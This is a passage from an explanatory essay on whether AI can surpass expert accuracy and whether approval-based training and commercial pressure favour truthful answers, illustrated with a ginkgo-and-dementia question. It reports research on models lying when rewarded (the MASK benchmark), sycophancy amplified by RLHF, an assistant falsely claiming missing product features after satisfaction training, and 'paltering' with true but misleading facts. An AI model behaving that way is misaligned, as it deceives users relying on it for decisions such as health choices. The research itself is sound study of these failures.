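# Whether AI can exceed human experts, and whether its training and its market reward truth

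## What accuracy, truthfulness and expert performance mean

Large language models are computer programs that learn to continue text by training on very large collections of human writing. Chatbots such as ChatGPT use that ability to answer questions, including many about health. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, reports that over 230 million people a week use it for health and wellness advice. *The risks of AI-generated health advice* (2026), an editorial in a medical journal, cites that figure in a warning about misleading answers.

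Whether such advice deserves trust depends partly on how much knowledge the system can contain, and whether that can exceed what human experts know. It also depends on whether the system's answers reflect that knowledge, since people's approval shaped its training and a company sells it. Researchers and journalists use "accurate", "truthful" and "honest" almost interchangeably, which obscures most of what is in dispute.

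A healthy woman of seventy who takes a ginkgo capsule every morning might ask a chatbot whether it lowers her chance of dementia, hoping to hear yes. The best evidence comes from a trial in which older people took either 240 milligrams of ginkgo a day or a placebo. Researchers ran it at four clinics over eight years, and *The Ginkgo Evaluation of Memory (GEM) Study*, a summary from NCCIH, the US government's centre for complementary medicine, calls it the largest trial of ginkgo and dementia to date. The ginkgo did not help. Over an average follow-up of about six years, 277 people on ginkgo and 246 on placebo developed dementia, according to a release titled *Ginkgo Evaluation of Memory (GEM) Study*.

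The chatbot might give her a plain yes, or a plain no with the trial result. It might tell her that ginkgo "may have some benefits for memory". Or it might correctly report that a recent review of trials found signs of better cognition in people who took ginkgo for six months, but leave out who those people were.

### Accuracy, truthfulness, honesty and calibration

Accuracy is how often a system's answers match the facts, measured against a ground truth. A ground truth is a record of the right answer that does not depend on the opinion of the experts being compared, such as the outcome of an event or a proof checked by a computer. The ginkgo trial provides one. Truthfulness means avoiding false statements, regardless of what the system internally represents as true. The two differ when a system declines to answer. A chatbot that declines every question about supplements is perfectly truthful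 because it never states a falsehood, but it gives the woman no information.

*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) defines three properties. A system is truthful if everything it states is true, honest if it believes everything it states (that is, represents it as true), and undeluded if everything it believes is true. A system that is both honest and undeluded is therefore truthful, but an honest system with false beliefs can state falsehoods.

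Imagine a language model whose training text stops in the autumn of 2008. Ginkgo was by then among the ten natural products Americans used most, and people credited it with improving memory and preventing Alzheimer's disease. NIH's *Ginkgo Study Fails To Find Benefit in Preventing Dementia* (2008), published when the trial reported, noted that no large study had rigorously tested those claims before. A model that had absorbed them would answer the woman with a yes. It would be honest, because its answer matched what it represented as true, but it would be wrong.

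Checking honesty requires knowing what a system represents as true. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) asked a model a factual question neutrally several times and took a consistent answer as its belief. They then gave the model a situation that rewarded a false answer, such as drafting a press statement, and compared its response with that belief. None of the 30 models they tested was explicitly honest in more than 46% of cases. Across 27 models, those trained with more computation tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). The models date from early 2025 or before, and the researchers wrote the situations to draw out lies, so the rates are weak evidence about ordinary conversation. The results do show that a model can gain knowledge without becoming more likely to report it.

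The method has limits. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) observes that honesty has no working definition where researchers have no insight into what a model assesses to be true. That is one reason Evans and colleagues would hold AI systems to a standard of truthfulness rather than honesty.

An answer can be accurate and still mislead. The chatbot might quote the woman a real review, *Ginkgo biloba for cognitive impairment and dementia (Review)*, in which Weiland, Ludeman and colleagues (2026) pooled trials for Cochrane, an organisation that publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence. In people who already had dementia, they found low-certainty evidence of better cognition after six months. In people with mild cognitive impairment, ginkgo probably did little or nothing. A chatbot that told a healthy woman only about the dementia patients would say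 nothing false, so a checker going through its answer sentence by sentence would pass it, but she would go on buying the capsules. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, call this use of literally true statements to mislead "paltering", and give the example of an assistant that praises an investment fund's strong past returns and omits the high risks.

A system is calibrated if, of the claims to which it gives 70% confidence, about 70% are true, and likewise at other levels of confidence. Calibration is a property of many claims together, and on its own it is easy to achieve. For *Evaluating the Reliability and Accuracy of an AI-Powered Search Engine* (Liu, Okuhara and colleagues, 2025), two physicians judged whether each of 30 popular supplements works against each of six conditions. They rated three of the 180 combinations effective. A system that gave every combination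 a 1.7% chance of being effective would be calibrated against their verdicts, but it could not identify the three effective ones. A system therefore also needs the ability to separate true claims from false ones.

This test can't be applied to the answer "may have some benefits", because it contains no number. When the same group put the questions to ChatGPT, 297 of its 360 answers used wording of that kind (Liu, Okuhara and colleagues, 2026, *Validity and reliability of ChatGPT's responses on dietary supplements in Japan*). The models were GPT-4 and GPT-4o, both long superseded.

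### How training scores an answer

Developers train a language model in stages, and each stage scores answers differently.

In the first stage of training, the model predicts human text by assigning a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The training procedure then adjusts the model to raise the probability of the token that came next. It doesn't check whether the text is true, so an answer about ginkgo gets a high probability if similar words tend to follow similar questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes this stage and those that follow.

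The likeliest answer therefore depends on the text that comes before it. The opening of a medical journal article is most likely to be followed by the trial result, while a hopeful question on a health forum will probably be followed by a yes or a "may help". Evans and colleagues found this weakness in GPT-3, a 2020 model, which would repeat that breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck. In the supplement study, Microsoft's Copilot, a chatbot that searches the web as it answers, replied to the 180 questions in 2023, and 72.7% of the links it cited led to unverified sources such as blogs and sales sites. This gives some idea of what the web offers on the subject, but the links are search results and not training text, so the comparison is loose.

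Many developers first train a language model to imitate example answers written by people, then use reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Human raters see two answers to the same question and pick the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns from thousands of these choices to predict which answers raters prefer. The developers then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour.

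The usual formula for the reward model, the Bradley–Terry model, sets the chance that raters prefer answer A to answer B at

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A))),

where r is the reward. Suppose raters compare the plain yes with the plain no and 60% choose the yes. (The figures here are invented.) The yes then earns a reward about 0.41 higher, the logarithm of 60/40. The trial appears nowhere in that calculation. If the raters know about it and care, it enters through their choices. If they don't, it is absent.

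The next step can make a model strongly favour an answer that raters only slightly prefer. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) starts from the standard result that ideal training of this kind multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr) and rescales, where r is the answer's reward and β measures how hard the developers optimise. Suppose the model answered yes 30% of the time before RLHF and no otherwise, and raters preferred yes by 60 to 40. The probability of yes rises to 39% with β at 1 and to 76% with β at 5. If raters had preferred no by the same margin, it would have fallen to about 5% with β at 5.

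So RLHF can favour either answer, depending on the raters. They may well reward a fact they can easily check. In an example that Liu, Shi and Sun take from a public dataset, the preferred answer named Cyril Ramaphosa as South Africa's president, and the rejected one named Jacob Zuma. The worry is about questions like the ginkgo one, where the rater may not know the answer and the user has made her hopes plain. The resulting failure is called sycophancy, where a system shifts its answer, against the evidence, towards what the user believes or wants to hear. For example, a sycophantic chatbot would answer yes to this woman and no to her sceptical neighbour.

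Liang and colleagues measured something close to it in a simulated shop, where an assistant had information on whether a product had the feature a customer wanted. The model claimed that a missing feature was present 11.8% of the time before training for user satisfaction, and 67.9% of the time afterwards. The model, Llama-3-8b, was small, and the setting made satisfying the customer conflict with telling the truth. Still, the result is a small-scale version of the ginkgo case, because answering yes scores best under that kind of approval.

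Companies also watch whether users come back. They may train on that directly, or keep whichever version of a product retains more people. It is harder to say which answer this favours. A user who gets the wrong time for a train finds out the same day and may stop asking. The woman with the capsules will not find out whether her answer was right, because if she stays well she may credit the ginkgo, and if she develops dementia she cannot know what would have happened without it. Unless a doctor or a newspaper corrects her, repeat use will probably favour "yes" or "may help" over "no". This is an inference from how little she can observe, and a user who values candour could behave differently.

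An outcome reward is based on a checkable result rather than on anyone's opinion of the answer. In mathematics and programming, a short program can check the result by comparing the final answer with the known one or running the code against tests. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, prefers such rewards wherever a task allows them, because they take little compute and are consistent, whereas a learned reward model is an approximation with errors that training can exploit. However, *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) notes that the method depends on reference answers that are easy to verify, which leaves out a great many questions.

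The ginkgo question falls somewhere in between. In 2000, developers could have asked a model to forecast the trial, then rewarded it when the result came in eight years later. If they had used a proper scoring rule, which gives the best expected score for stating one's real confidence, a forecast of "no" would have scored best. They can give the reward sooner by using trials that have already finished, provided the model has not read the results. Even then, the reward depends only on what developers check. A reward for getting the trial right favours the plain "no", as accuracy does, but a reward for avoiding false sentences would also accept the selective quotation about dementia patients.

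### What it means to exceed the experts

An expert baseline is the human standard that a system is compared with. It may be an average practitioner, the best individual, or a panel, working under stated conditions. This choice can decide the result. Suppose five doctors each answer 70% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly, and their errors are independent. A majority vote among them will be right about 84% of the time, so a system that scores 78% beats each doctor but loses to the panel. Real doctors read the same textbooks and tend to make the same mistakes, so a real panel would gain less, but the gap between panel and individual is often still large enough to matter.

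"Best individual" may also mean only the best of a few people. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI systems design and interpret experiments, uses the best human attempt on each task as its expert baseline. The organisers recruited 24 people with directly relevant research experience, paid each to spend 4 to 16 hours reading up on the field, and gave them the same computing budget, time limit and coding assistant as the AI systems. This makes the comparison fairer than most. But the minimum is two experts per task, and the better of two good researchers may be well short of the best in the world.

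*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for AI evaluations in chemistry and biology, asks developers to state how many people were in the human comparison group, what their qualifications were and how they were recruited. Without these details, outsiders cannot tell what kind of expert the system has beaten. Earlier claims that AI had outperformed humans on language tests show why such details matter. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) examined those claims and concluded that flaws in the tests had favoured the machines or made the comparison unfair. It did not conclude that humans were still ahead, because the flawed tests could not establish that either.

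The ground truth matters as much as the choice of humans. Copilot's answers about supplements matched the answer key only 32% to 36% of the time, depending on the mode. The key was the consensus of two physicians who had read government summaries of the research. It is good enough to show that a chatbot is badly wrong when it calls 29% to 48% of the combinations effective. But it could never show a chatbot doing better than the physicians, because every disagreement with them counts as an error, even when the chatbot is right. A system can be shown to exceed experts only when it is judged against evidence that could also prove the experts wrong, such as the ginkgo trial.

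### The two questions

People disagree about whether an AI system trained to be accurate can know and judge better than the best human experts. Some expect it to stay near their level, because it learns from human writing and from the corrections of people who cannot reliably recognise an answer better than their own. Others expect it to surpass them, because it can learn from outcomes, tests and proofs where no human judge could correct it.

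People disagree about whether the AI systems they actually use will tell them the truth. One view is that training on approval and the pursuit of profit favour the convenient falsehood, a false or misleading answer that prevails because it pleases the user or benefits the provider. The opposing view is that accuracy is profitable, because customers who are harmed by acting on wrong answers switch to other providers, and that developers know enough about training to meet the demand for accuracy.

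## The case that AI stays near the level of human experts

People who expect AI to stay near the level of human experts give different reasons. Some say a system trained on human writing can only repeat what people already know. Others say that much of the world is too random for anyone to predict better than trained people already do, or that in many fields the right answer becomes known too late to learn from. These arguments cover different fields, and someone can accept one without accepting the others.

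### Learning from people

*Imitation versus Innovation* (2023), by the psychologist Alison Gopnik and her co-authors, distinguishes two ways of gaining an ability. Imitation passes knowledge or skill from one agent to another, so a learner can use discoveries it did not have to make. Innovation produces the discoveries. The paper argues that if a large model writes grammatical text, that suggests an agent can acquire grammar through imitation alone, by "extracting existing knowledge encoded in the minds of others". It connects this to the difference between passing on what people say and finding out what is true.

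The first stage of training could keep a model near the level of the texts it learns from. The model's penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the words that came next. Suppose, with invented figures, that 80% of the texts on some question repeat a mistake and 20% get it right. A model that gives the mistake a probability of 80% and the correct answer 20% has an average penalty of 0.50. If it instead gives the correct answer 90% and the mistake 10%, the average penalty rises to 1.86. Training therefore pushes a model that favours the correct answer back towards the common mistake.

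Human labels impose a similar limit. If the specialists who label a set of scans all miss the same faint tumour, a model scores best by missing it too. The argument is weaker where specialists make different mistakes, since training can average out some of them and make the model more accurate than any one specialist.

Text also omits much of what experts know. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor point out that organisations hold a lot of tacit knowledge that nobody has written down. For a related reason, they are unimpressed by GPT-4's reported score in the top 10% on the bar exam. The exam mostly tests the retrieval and use of memorised information, which language models do well, and is a poor measure of the ability to practise law.

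The imitation argument is about a method of training, so it applies to any subject a system learns only from text and human judgments. It does not apply to chess, where the program AlphaZero surpassed every human by playing against itself. It is also much weaker in mathematics and programming now that developers train on outcome rewards in those fields. The subtitle of Gopnik's paper refers to what the models "cannot (yet)" do, and the qualifier "yet" seems right.

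The argument also allows for a system that knows more than any single person. A model that has absorbed the textbooks of every medical specialty could outperform each doctor outside that doctor's own field. But if the argument is right, the model could do no better on any question than the best available expert. A system trained only on human text and ratings would refute the argument if it consistently answered correctly where those experts are wrong, as checked against a ground truth. Commercial models are poor tests of this because many of them also learn from outcomes, so a success could come from either kind of training.

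### Uncertainty that nobody can remove

Narayanan and Kapoor's main argument is that people owe their abilities more to knowledge and tools than to biology, so an AI system should be compared with people who also have good tools. This argument applies however the system learns. Such people's important remaining weakness is slowness. Speed is decisive in chess, where a person teamed with a machine can hardly do better than defer to it. But most work doesn't require fast sequential calculation. Where it does, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers automate the fast part and leave people in charge of the whole system.

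They therefore expect AI to "blow past human performance" in relatively few real-world cognitive tasks. In many others, they think the "irreducible error" is high because the outcomes are partly random, and that people are already close to the best possible performance.

The Brier score, a common measure of forecasts, makes the idea concrete. It is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower is better. If the real chance of an event is q and a forecaster says p, the expected score is

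q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

The first term is the irreducible error, which is 0.24 for a candidate with a 60% chance of winning. A forecaster who says 70% has an expected score of 0.25, so a perfect forecaster would beat her by only 0.01, which is her second term. Narayanan and Kapoor in effect claim that trained people have already made the second term small.

They predict that AI "will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans", "particularly teams of ...", at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They make the same prediction about "persuading people to act against their own self-interest".

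Narayanan and Kapoor don't say how large a lead would be meaningful. They also say they are unsure how much to allow for minor human weaknesses, such as poor calibration in forecasting or limited patience in persuasion, so a lead that came entirely from better calibration might not count. The passage gives no date, although Ren and Khoja (2025), in *Predictions on AI (2026–2060)*, read its forecasting prediction as covering at least a decade. The essay as a whole describes what Narayanan and Kapoor consider the median outcome, in a world where AI is far more advanced than in 2025.

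The condition about self-interest matters just as much. Narayanan and Kapoor discuss tests in which an AI system tried either to change people's beliefs, which required no sacrifice, or to persuade them to donate a £20 bonus to charity. People often give to charity willingly, so these tests don't necessarily show whether AI could talk someone into a dangerous act. The prediction would be wrong if AI did clearly better than trained human persuaders at getting people to harm their own interests. Researchers can hardly test this ethically with serious harm at stake, so the evidence may have to come from cases of fraud.

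The blogger Scott Alexander, a co-author of the rapid-progress scenario *AI 2027*, objected that evolution never selected people for the best possible Brier score, so there was no reason to think they had reached it. Narayanan and Kapoor replied in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that they had never meant a biological maximum. They argued that forecasting, unlike chess, has a fairly simple computational structure, so trained teams with simple tools can reach almost all the achievable accuracy. The irreducible error depends on the available data, they wrote, so better polling leads to better forecasts, and research done with AI might also improve human training.

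This position is more plausible, but parts of it are harder to test. If the human team may use an AI forecaster as one of its tools, it can copy the AI's answers and never fall behind. The forecasting prediction avoids this problem only because it limits the team to *simple* tools. The broader statement, that AI is not usefully described as more intelligent than people acting with its help, is nearly true by definition.

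They do not appear to have withdrawn either prediction. *At a glance*, their own selection of their essays up to August 2026, includes no title that announces a revision. In *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (2025), Kapoor and his co-authors accepted that AI would probably reach top scores on existing benchmarks by 2028. But they expected it to keep failing at routine real-world tasks through at least 2029, so they conceded little about whether AI's forecasting ability has a ceiling.

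People who accept the argument for forecasting disagree about how far it extends to other fields. Daniel Reeves and his colleagues compared prediction markets, where people bet on events, with simple statistical models of American sports and film takings. The markets' typical error was only about 3% smaller for sport and 6% smaller for films. In *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting* (2026), published in his newsletter AGI Friday, Reeves likens most forecasting to predicting next month's weather. Yet he expects AI to become "wildly superhuman at most things, just not forecasting in particular". Narayanan and Kapoor instead treat chess, where AI far exceeds people, as the exception. Reeves is speaking of the next couple of years, and allows that his view may not hold for an actual superintelligence.

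In *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* (2026), Alexander replies to Reeves that leagues design sport to be unpredictable, using salary caps and drafts to even out the teams. In the sports study, the markets improved on a constant guess of 50% by 0.04 Brier points. On the forecasting site Metaculus, where most questions are geopolitical, professional forecasters improve on it by 0.13. This is a good reason not to apply the sports figures to politics, but it is weak evidence that anyone could forecast much better than the professionals, because some geopolitical questions are easy, such as whether the United States will bomb Canada next month.

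Alexander leans about 70–30 towards AI going far beyond the best human forecasters, but his rough estimates of the limit are modest. If a market gives a 50% chance to an event that will in fact happen, he estimates that the best possible AI would on average give it between 54% and 62%. This makes the gap between the two camps smaller than the word "superhuman" suggests. He calls part of the calculation napkin maths, and it rests on loose analogies with chess and with past gains in forecasting.

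AI would refute the forecasting prediction by keeping a clear lead over trained teams with simple tools across a large, representative set of geopolitical questions. A small lead takes many questions to establish. If one forecaster says 70% and another says 60% about events whose real chance is 70%, the better forecaster's expected lead reaches twice its standard error after roughly 340 independent questions. The Metaculus Cup, a seasonal tournament for people and AI systems, has about fifty. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026), Alexander judged the best people and the best AI systems too close to tell apart, which is consistent with either a plateau or continued improvement. He thinks two more years should settle it.

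There is also disagreement about who counts as a trained human. Ren and Khoja gave a 60% chance that, by the end of November 2026, AI would meaningfully outperform most trained forecasters who work without AI. They would accept a lower Brier score than that of a platform such as Metaculus as proof. *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*, published by Good Judgment, objects that even Metaculus's professionals are not equivalent to Good Judgment's certified Superforecasters, who work in teams. Good Judgment has an obvious interest in this claim because it sells human forecasts, but the objection is relevant because Narayanan and Kapoor made their prediction most firmly about teams. *AI is not normal technology*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, argues that both of Narayanan and Kapoor's predictions have already been falsified or soon will be.

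### Outcomes that come late or never

Even where experts leave room for improvement, a system needs results to learn from. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast AlphaZero, which learned from its own games in a few hours, with self-driving cars, which needed over two decades. Better cars could drive in more realistic conditions, which produced better data, but safety limited how much driving each round of improvement could add. Narayanan and Kapoor expect even tighter limits on gaining knowledge about society, which may require experiments on people or organisations, from drug trials to tests of economic policy. Societies probably won't allow developers to scale those up quickly.

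They offer these points mainly to explain why AI's effects will arrive slowly. The points also apply to accuracy, because a developer has little to reward in a field that yields few outcomes. In policy, a government sees what happened after it raised a tax but not what would have happened otherwise. In strategy, major wars are few and unlike one another. Some professional work has no single right answer. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of preparing a legal filing, where reasonable people can disagree about strategy. History is perhaps the extreme case, because nobody will observe an outcome that settles why an empire fell. Other historians have to judge the answer, so a system trained on their verdicts is again imitating human judgment.

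Alexander asked two AI forecasters whether the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. One gave a 7% chance and the other 8.8%, while a human superforecaster (someone with an exceptional forecasting record) gave 5–10%. The agreement is reassuring, but all three could share the same mistake, and nobody can check the forecasts before 2040. Even then, checking may be impossible, because the country doesn't routinely count colds.

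The available scores come disproportionately from questions that resolve quickly. In *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*, Good Judgment notes that only a fraction of the questions in ForecastBench, a test from the Forecasting Research Institute, have resolved. The resolved questions lean towards the shortest horizons and questions built from datasets, where AI has structural advantages. Alexander is otherwise optimistic about AI forecasters, but is unsure whether they would outperform the smart people one trusts at predicting how mass immigration will affect Western society over many decades.

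A serious weakness of this argument is that human experts lack feedback too. A political strategist can't practise on repeated wars any more than a machine can. Slow feedback is a reason to doubt that AI will pull far ahead through practice, but it also suggests that the experts may not be very good, which would make them easier to beat. AI may have more room to improve on experts here than in election forecasting. Alexander suggests that someone who fully understood AI and economics might find almost no randomness in whether AI will take most jobs by 2050. If so, irreducible uncertainty would be a poor reason to expect a plateau on that question, and the case for one would have to rest on the lack of feedback.

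The argument also assumes that skill gained on questions that can be checked quickly doesn't carry over to ones that take longer. A developer could test this by training a model only on text written before 1990, then comparing its forecasts for the following thirty years with those that experts published at the time. If the model's forecasts were clearly more accurate, that would refute the argument for much of policy and strategy, provided that no later information had leaked into the training text. In history, researchers could ask a system and a group of historians what a sealed archive contains, then open it. Many historical questions can't be checked this way. For those, the argument shows only that nobody could train AI on the right answers or demonstrate that it had found them, which leaves open whether AI can be more accurate than the experts.

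## The case that training for accuracy takes AI past experts

People who expect AI to surpass human experts accept that a system trained on human text learns people's mistakes along with their knowledge. They argue that it can still outperform the people it learned from, and that developers can also train it in ways that don't depend on human opinion. Some of the mechanisms they cite remove only mistakes that differ from one expert to another. Others can correct a mistake that every expert makes, which a system must be able to do to surpass a whole profession.

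### Averaging out error

Psychologists found decades ago that a simple model of an expert could be more accurate than the expert. The finding came out of a long comparison of two ways to predict outcomes such as a student's grades or a patient's diagnosis. An expert can judge from a set of test scores, or a formula can multiply each score by a fixed weight and add the results. Paul Meehl reviewed the evidence in a 1954 book and concluded that the formulas predicted better. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, searched the literature again and found no study in which clinicians beat a formula that used the same information.

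Those formulas took their weights from outcomes. Goldberg's *Man Versus Model of Man* (1970) took them from experts. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists had used scores from a personality questionnaire to rate 861 psychiatric patients on a scale from least to most psychotic. Goldberg fitted a formula to each psychologist's ratings without using the patients' actual diagnoses, a technique known as judgmental bootstrapping. Even so, 86% of the formulas matched the diagnoses more closely than the ratings they were fitted to.

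Goldberg's explanation was that people are inconsistent. A tired or distracted psychologist may rate the same profile differently on different days, while a formula always gives the same answer. He worked from an equation that, in simpler notation, is

judge's accuracy = M × R + E.

Accuracy here is the correlation with the diagnosis. M is the formula's accuracy, R is how closely the formula reproduces the judge's ratings, and E is the accuracy from patterns in the ratings that the formula misses. For the typical psychologist, M was 0.31, R was 0.77 and E was about 0.05. Multiplying M by R and adding E gives roughly the accuracy of 0.28 that Goldberg measured. The typical psychologist lost about 0.07 by departing from the formula and gained back only about 0.05 from informative departures.

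The improvement is small, and averaging the ratings of all 29 psychologists did better, at 0.35. A formula fitted to that average scored 0.33, so modelling added nothing once averaging had removed most of the inconsistency. The best single psychologist reached 0.39, higher than the averaged ratings. The standard is also a problem, because the diagnoses came from hospitals and clinics and were themselves clinical judgments.

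Removing inconsistency can't be the whole explanation either. Dawes (1972), in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, reported that even formulas with random weights beat real judges, as long as each score counted in the right direction. His 1979 article described a formula that weighted three facts about applicants to a graduate school equally. Its scores correlated 0.48 with teachers' later ratings of the students, against 0.19 for the admissions committee's, although the committee's figure covered only 23 students. Some of the formulas' advantage evidently comes from adding up the facts in a simple, steady way, regardless of what the judge knew. People still had to choose which facts to include, which Dawes thought they did well.

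Averaging improves accuracy much more when there are many experts. Suppose 101 experts answer yes-or-no questions, each is right 60% of the time, and their errors are independent. On average about 61 of them will be right on a given question, with a standard deviation of about 5, so the majority is right about 98% of the time.

If the experts all share one misconception that makes them wrong on 20% of the questions, each can still be right 60% of the time by getting 75% of the other questions right. The majority will be right on nearly all of those but wrong on every question the misconception affects, so it cannot get past 80%, however many experts vote. Goldberg quoted a warning from 1965 that his own method had the same weakness, because a model of judges who share misconceptions about the evidence will reproduce them.

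Something like this vote can happen in a language model without anyone setting it up. The model gives each possible continuation a probability, and a setting called temperature determines how it chooses among them. At a temperature of 1, it picks each continuation with the probability it assigned. Near 0, it almost always picks the most likely one. Suppose that in some chess position 40% of players find the good move, while the rest divide evenly among six bad ones. A model that has learned these frequencies plays the good move 40% of the time at a temperature of 1. Near 0, it plays the good move almost every time, even though most players miss it, because no single bad move is as common.

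*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) tested this on game records from the chess website Lichess. The models learned only to predict the next character of a record, without being given the rules, a view of the board or the players' ratings. Three models trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500 respectively. The researchers then estimated each model's rating from 300 games against Stockfish, a chess program.

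At a temperature of 0.001, the models with caps of 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500, well above any player they had learned from. This advantage disappeared at a temperature of 1. The researchers had proved that this would happen in an idealised setting where all the experts face the same positions. A model that makes each choice as often as the experts do gets their average score, which cannot be higher than the best expert's score.

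The model with a cap of 1500 never played better than the players it learned from. Zhang and colleagues suspect that its training games were too alike, because they found that players' moves in common positions varied less as the cap rose. They suggest that a player rated 1000 plays like a 1500 player who makes extra random mistakes, but that a 1500 player does not play like a 2000 player who does the same. The better players presumably shared their remaining weaknesses, so a vote could not remove them.

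Zhang and Malach's (2024) blog post about the work, *Transcendence*, mentions that an earlier program, Maia, learned from players rated 1100 to 1200 and also plays at about 1500, which the post gives as roughly the average player's rating. So in these experiments, training on weak players' games produced an average player, which is no evidence that voting could make a model better than masters. The researchers warn that removing errors in this way does not show that a model can find solutions a human expert could not. Programmable Mutter's *When AIs outperform the experts that train them, is that AGI?* goes further and argues that the result supports Gopnik's view, because the model is drawing out what a group of people already knew.

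Voting works even better where there are many ways to be wrong. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model on the writing of 100 simulated experts, each of whom had only 20% of a set of invented facts right. The model answered more than 80% of questions correctly. The experts' mistakes were scattered over many wrong names, so the right name was usually still the most common. On yes-or-no questions, most of these experts would have given the same wrong answer.

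### Combining what different experts know

Experts also know about different subjects, and a model can take each answer from people who know the subject. Cunningham (2023), in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, points out that people tend to write about their own subjects, so the most likely answer to a question about water resembles a hydrologist's, and the most likely answer about insects resembles an entomologist's. This fails where the people who write most about a subject are poorly informed. In Cunningham's example, the most likely answer to a question about Virgos is an astrologer's.

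Abreu and colleagues tested this too, with simulated experts who each had only 1% or 10% of the facts right. With enough of these specialists, the model answered almost perfectly, and it did better the more each expert kept to subjects they knew. Combining specialists' knowledge in this way lets a chatbot discuss both cryptography and Dostoevsky. The chatbot could beat every individual on a broad exam, but on any one question it would only match the best specialist.

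Cunningham distinguishes several meanings of "superhuman". A system could make smaller errors than the average person, than the best single person across all the questions, or than whoever is best at each particular question. The third standard is much harder to meet. He argues that averaging and specialisation can meet the first two but not the third. If the imitation argument is right, AI will not meet the third standard.

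One way AI could pass experts is by combining facts that different people know. Suppose one expert writes that an inventor was born in a certain town, and another writes that the town lies on a certain river. Neither knows which river the inventor was born beside. Abreu and colleagues gave a model with a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) many such pairs of facts, along with example questions that combined two facts from the same expert. The model then correctly answered 34% of the questions that combined facts from different experts, compared with 20% for simple guessing strategies. When it first wrote out the intermediate step, the town in this example, it got over 60% right.

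No simulated expert could have answered those questions alone, but two of them talking to each other could have, so passing Cunningham's hardest test this way does not mean beating a panel. The deductions were also short, and the researchers had removed all the experts' mistakes in this part of the experiment. If every source gives the wrong town, the model will name the wrong river. Today's systems reason at far greater length than this small model, so its scores are a poor guide to how far they can go, but they still need true premises.

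Cunningham wrote in 2023 that he had not found a crisp question that a language model could answer and no human could. He noted that many tests could not reveal one because they treat human answers as correct.

### Predicting what people record

Besides opinions, text contains measurements, prices and match results that the people who wrote them down often couldn't have predicted. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that AI more capable than people would be extremely dangerous, build on this point in *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It.

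Their example is the astronomer Tycho Brahe, who spent the late 1500s recording the positions of the planets but never worked out the laws behind them. An AI trained only on texts written up to 1601, including Brahe's journal, would have to predict each of his entries for Mars. Seen from Earth, Mars sometimes appears to move backwards across the sky, and the AI would score better if it could anticipate when. Training would therefore strengthen whatever inside the AI helps it work out how planets move, which Brahe could not do.

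Here, the penalty that pushes a model towards a common mistake pushes it away from one, because the text it must predict records where Mars was. An AI that shared the astronomers' errors about planetary motion would predict that text less accurately than one that did not. In principle, then, training an AI to imitate text can correct a mistake that every expert makes, if the text records enough facts that conflict with it.

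Getting this knowledge out of the model may take a carefully worded prompt. Cunningham compares two prompts about the position of Venus on 16 June. If the prompt is a question, the most likely continuation is what a person would answer, mistakes included. If it begins "On June the 16th Venus was observed to be", the most likely continuation is an observation. A model that understands astronomy better than its sources should continue the two prompts differently, and only the second would reveal its better understanding. Ordinary users ask questions, so they would get the astronomers' mistake.

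It is also unclear how strongly training pushes towards such discoveries. A few thousand planetary positions make up a tiny part of all text, and a model might predict them fairly well by repeating past patterns. Yudkowsky and Soares claim only that training could lead to such discoveries in principle. They thought language models were "not quite there yet", and mention studies in which models trained on orbits failed to apply Newton's laws. If better models recovered an unknown law from records like Brahe's, that would be strong evidence for their argument.

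### Learning from outcomes

A system trained to imitate people gets its best score by matching their answers, and one trained on approval gets it by pleasing them. With an outcome reward, a system scores higher by departing from experts when they are wrong, and nothing in the reward stops it from improving once it has overtaken them. Outcome rewards remove the human ceiling in this sense, though other limits remain, such as chance and a shortage of data.

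Board games are the clearest case. AlphaGo, a Go program, learned extensively from human games and went on to beat the best players. Yudkowsky and Soares note that its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games and became stronger still. It learned by self-play, in which a program plays both sides and training makes it more likely to repeat moves that lead to wins. If every professional wrongly avoided some move, a program that copied them would avoid it too. In self-play, the program sometimes tries the move, wins more often than expected, and learns to play it. But self-play needs exact rules and millions of quick, inexpensive games, and few professions have an equivalent.

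Hospitals record what happens to patients, and a formula fitted to those outcomes can predict them better than doctors do. Dawes describes a study of 193 people with Hodgkin's disease, all of whom died. Doctors noted features of each patient's biopsy and then rated how severe the disease was. Their ratings had almost no relation to how long the patients lived. A formula fitted to the survival times did predict them using the same features, so the doctors had noted the right things but combined them badly.

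Knee X-rays give a more recent example. Radiologists grade arthritis on a scale that doctors developed decades ago in white British populations. Black patients in the United States report more pain than other patients with the same grade, so many researchers had looked for causes outside the knee, such as stress. In 2021, American researchers tested another explanation by training a neural network to predict the patient's reported pain from each X-ray, rather than the radiologist's grade.

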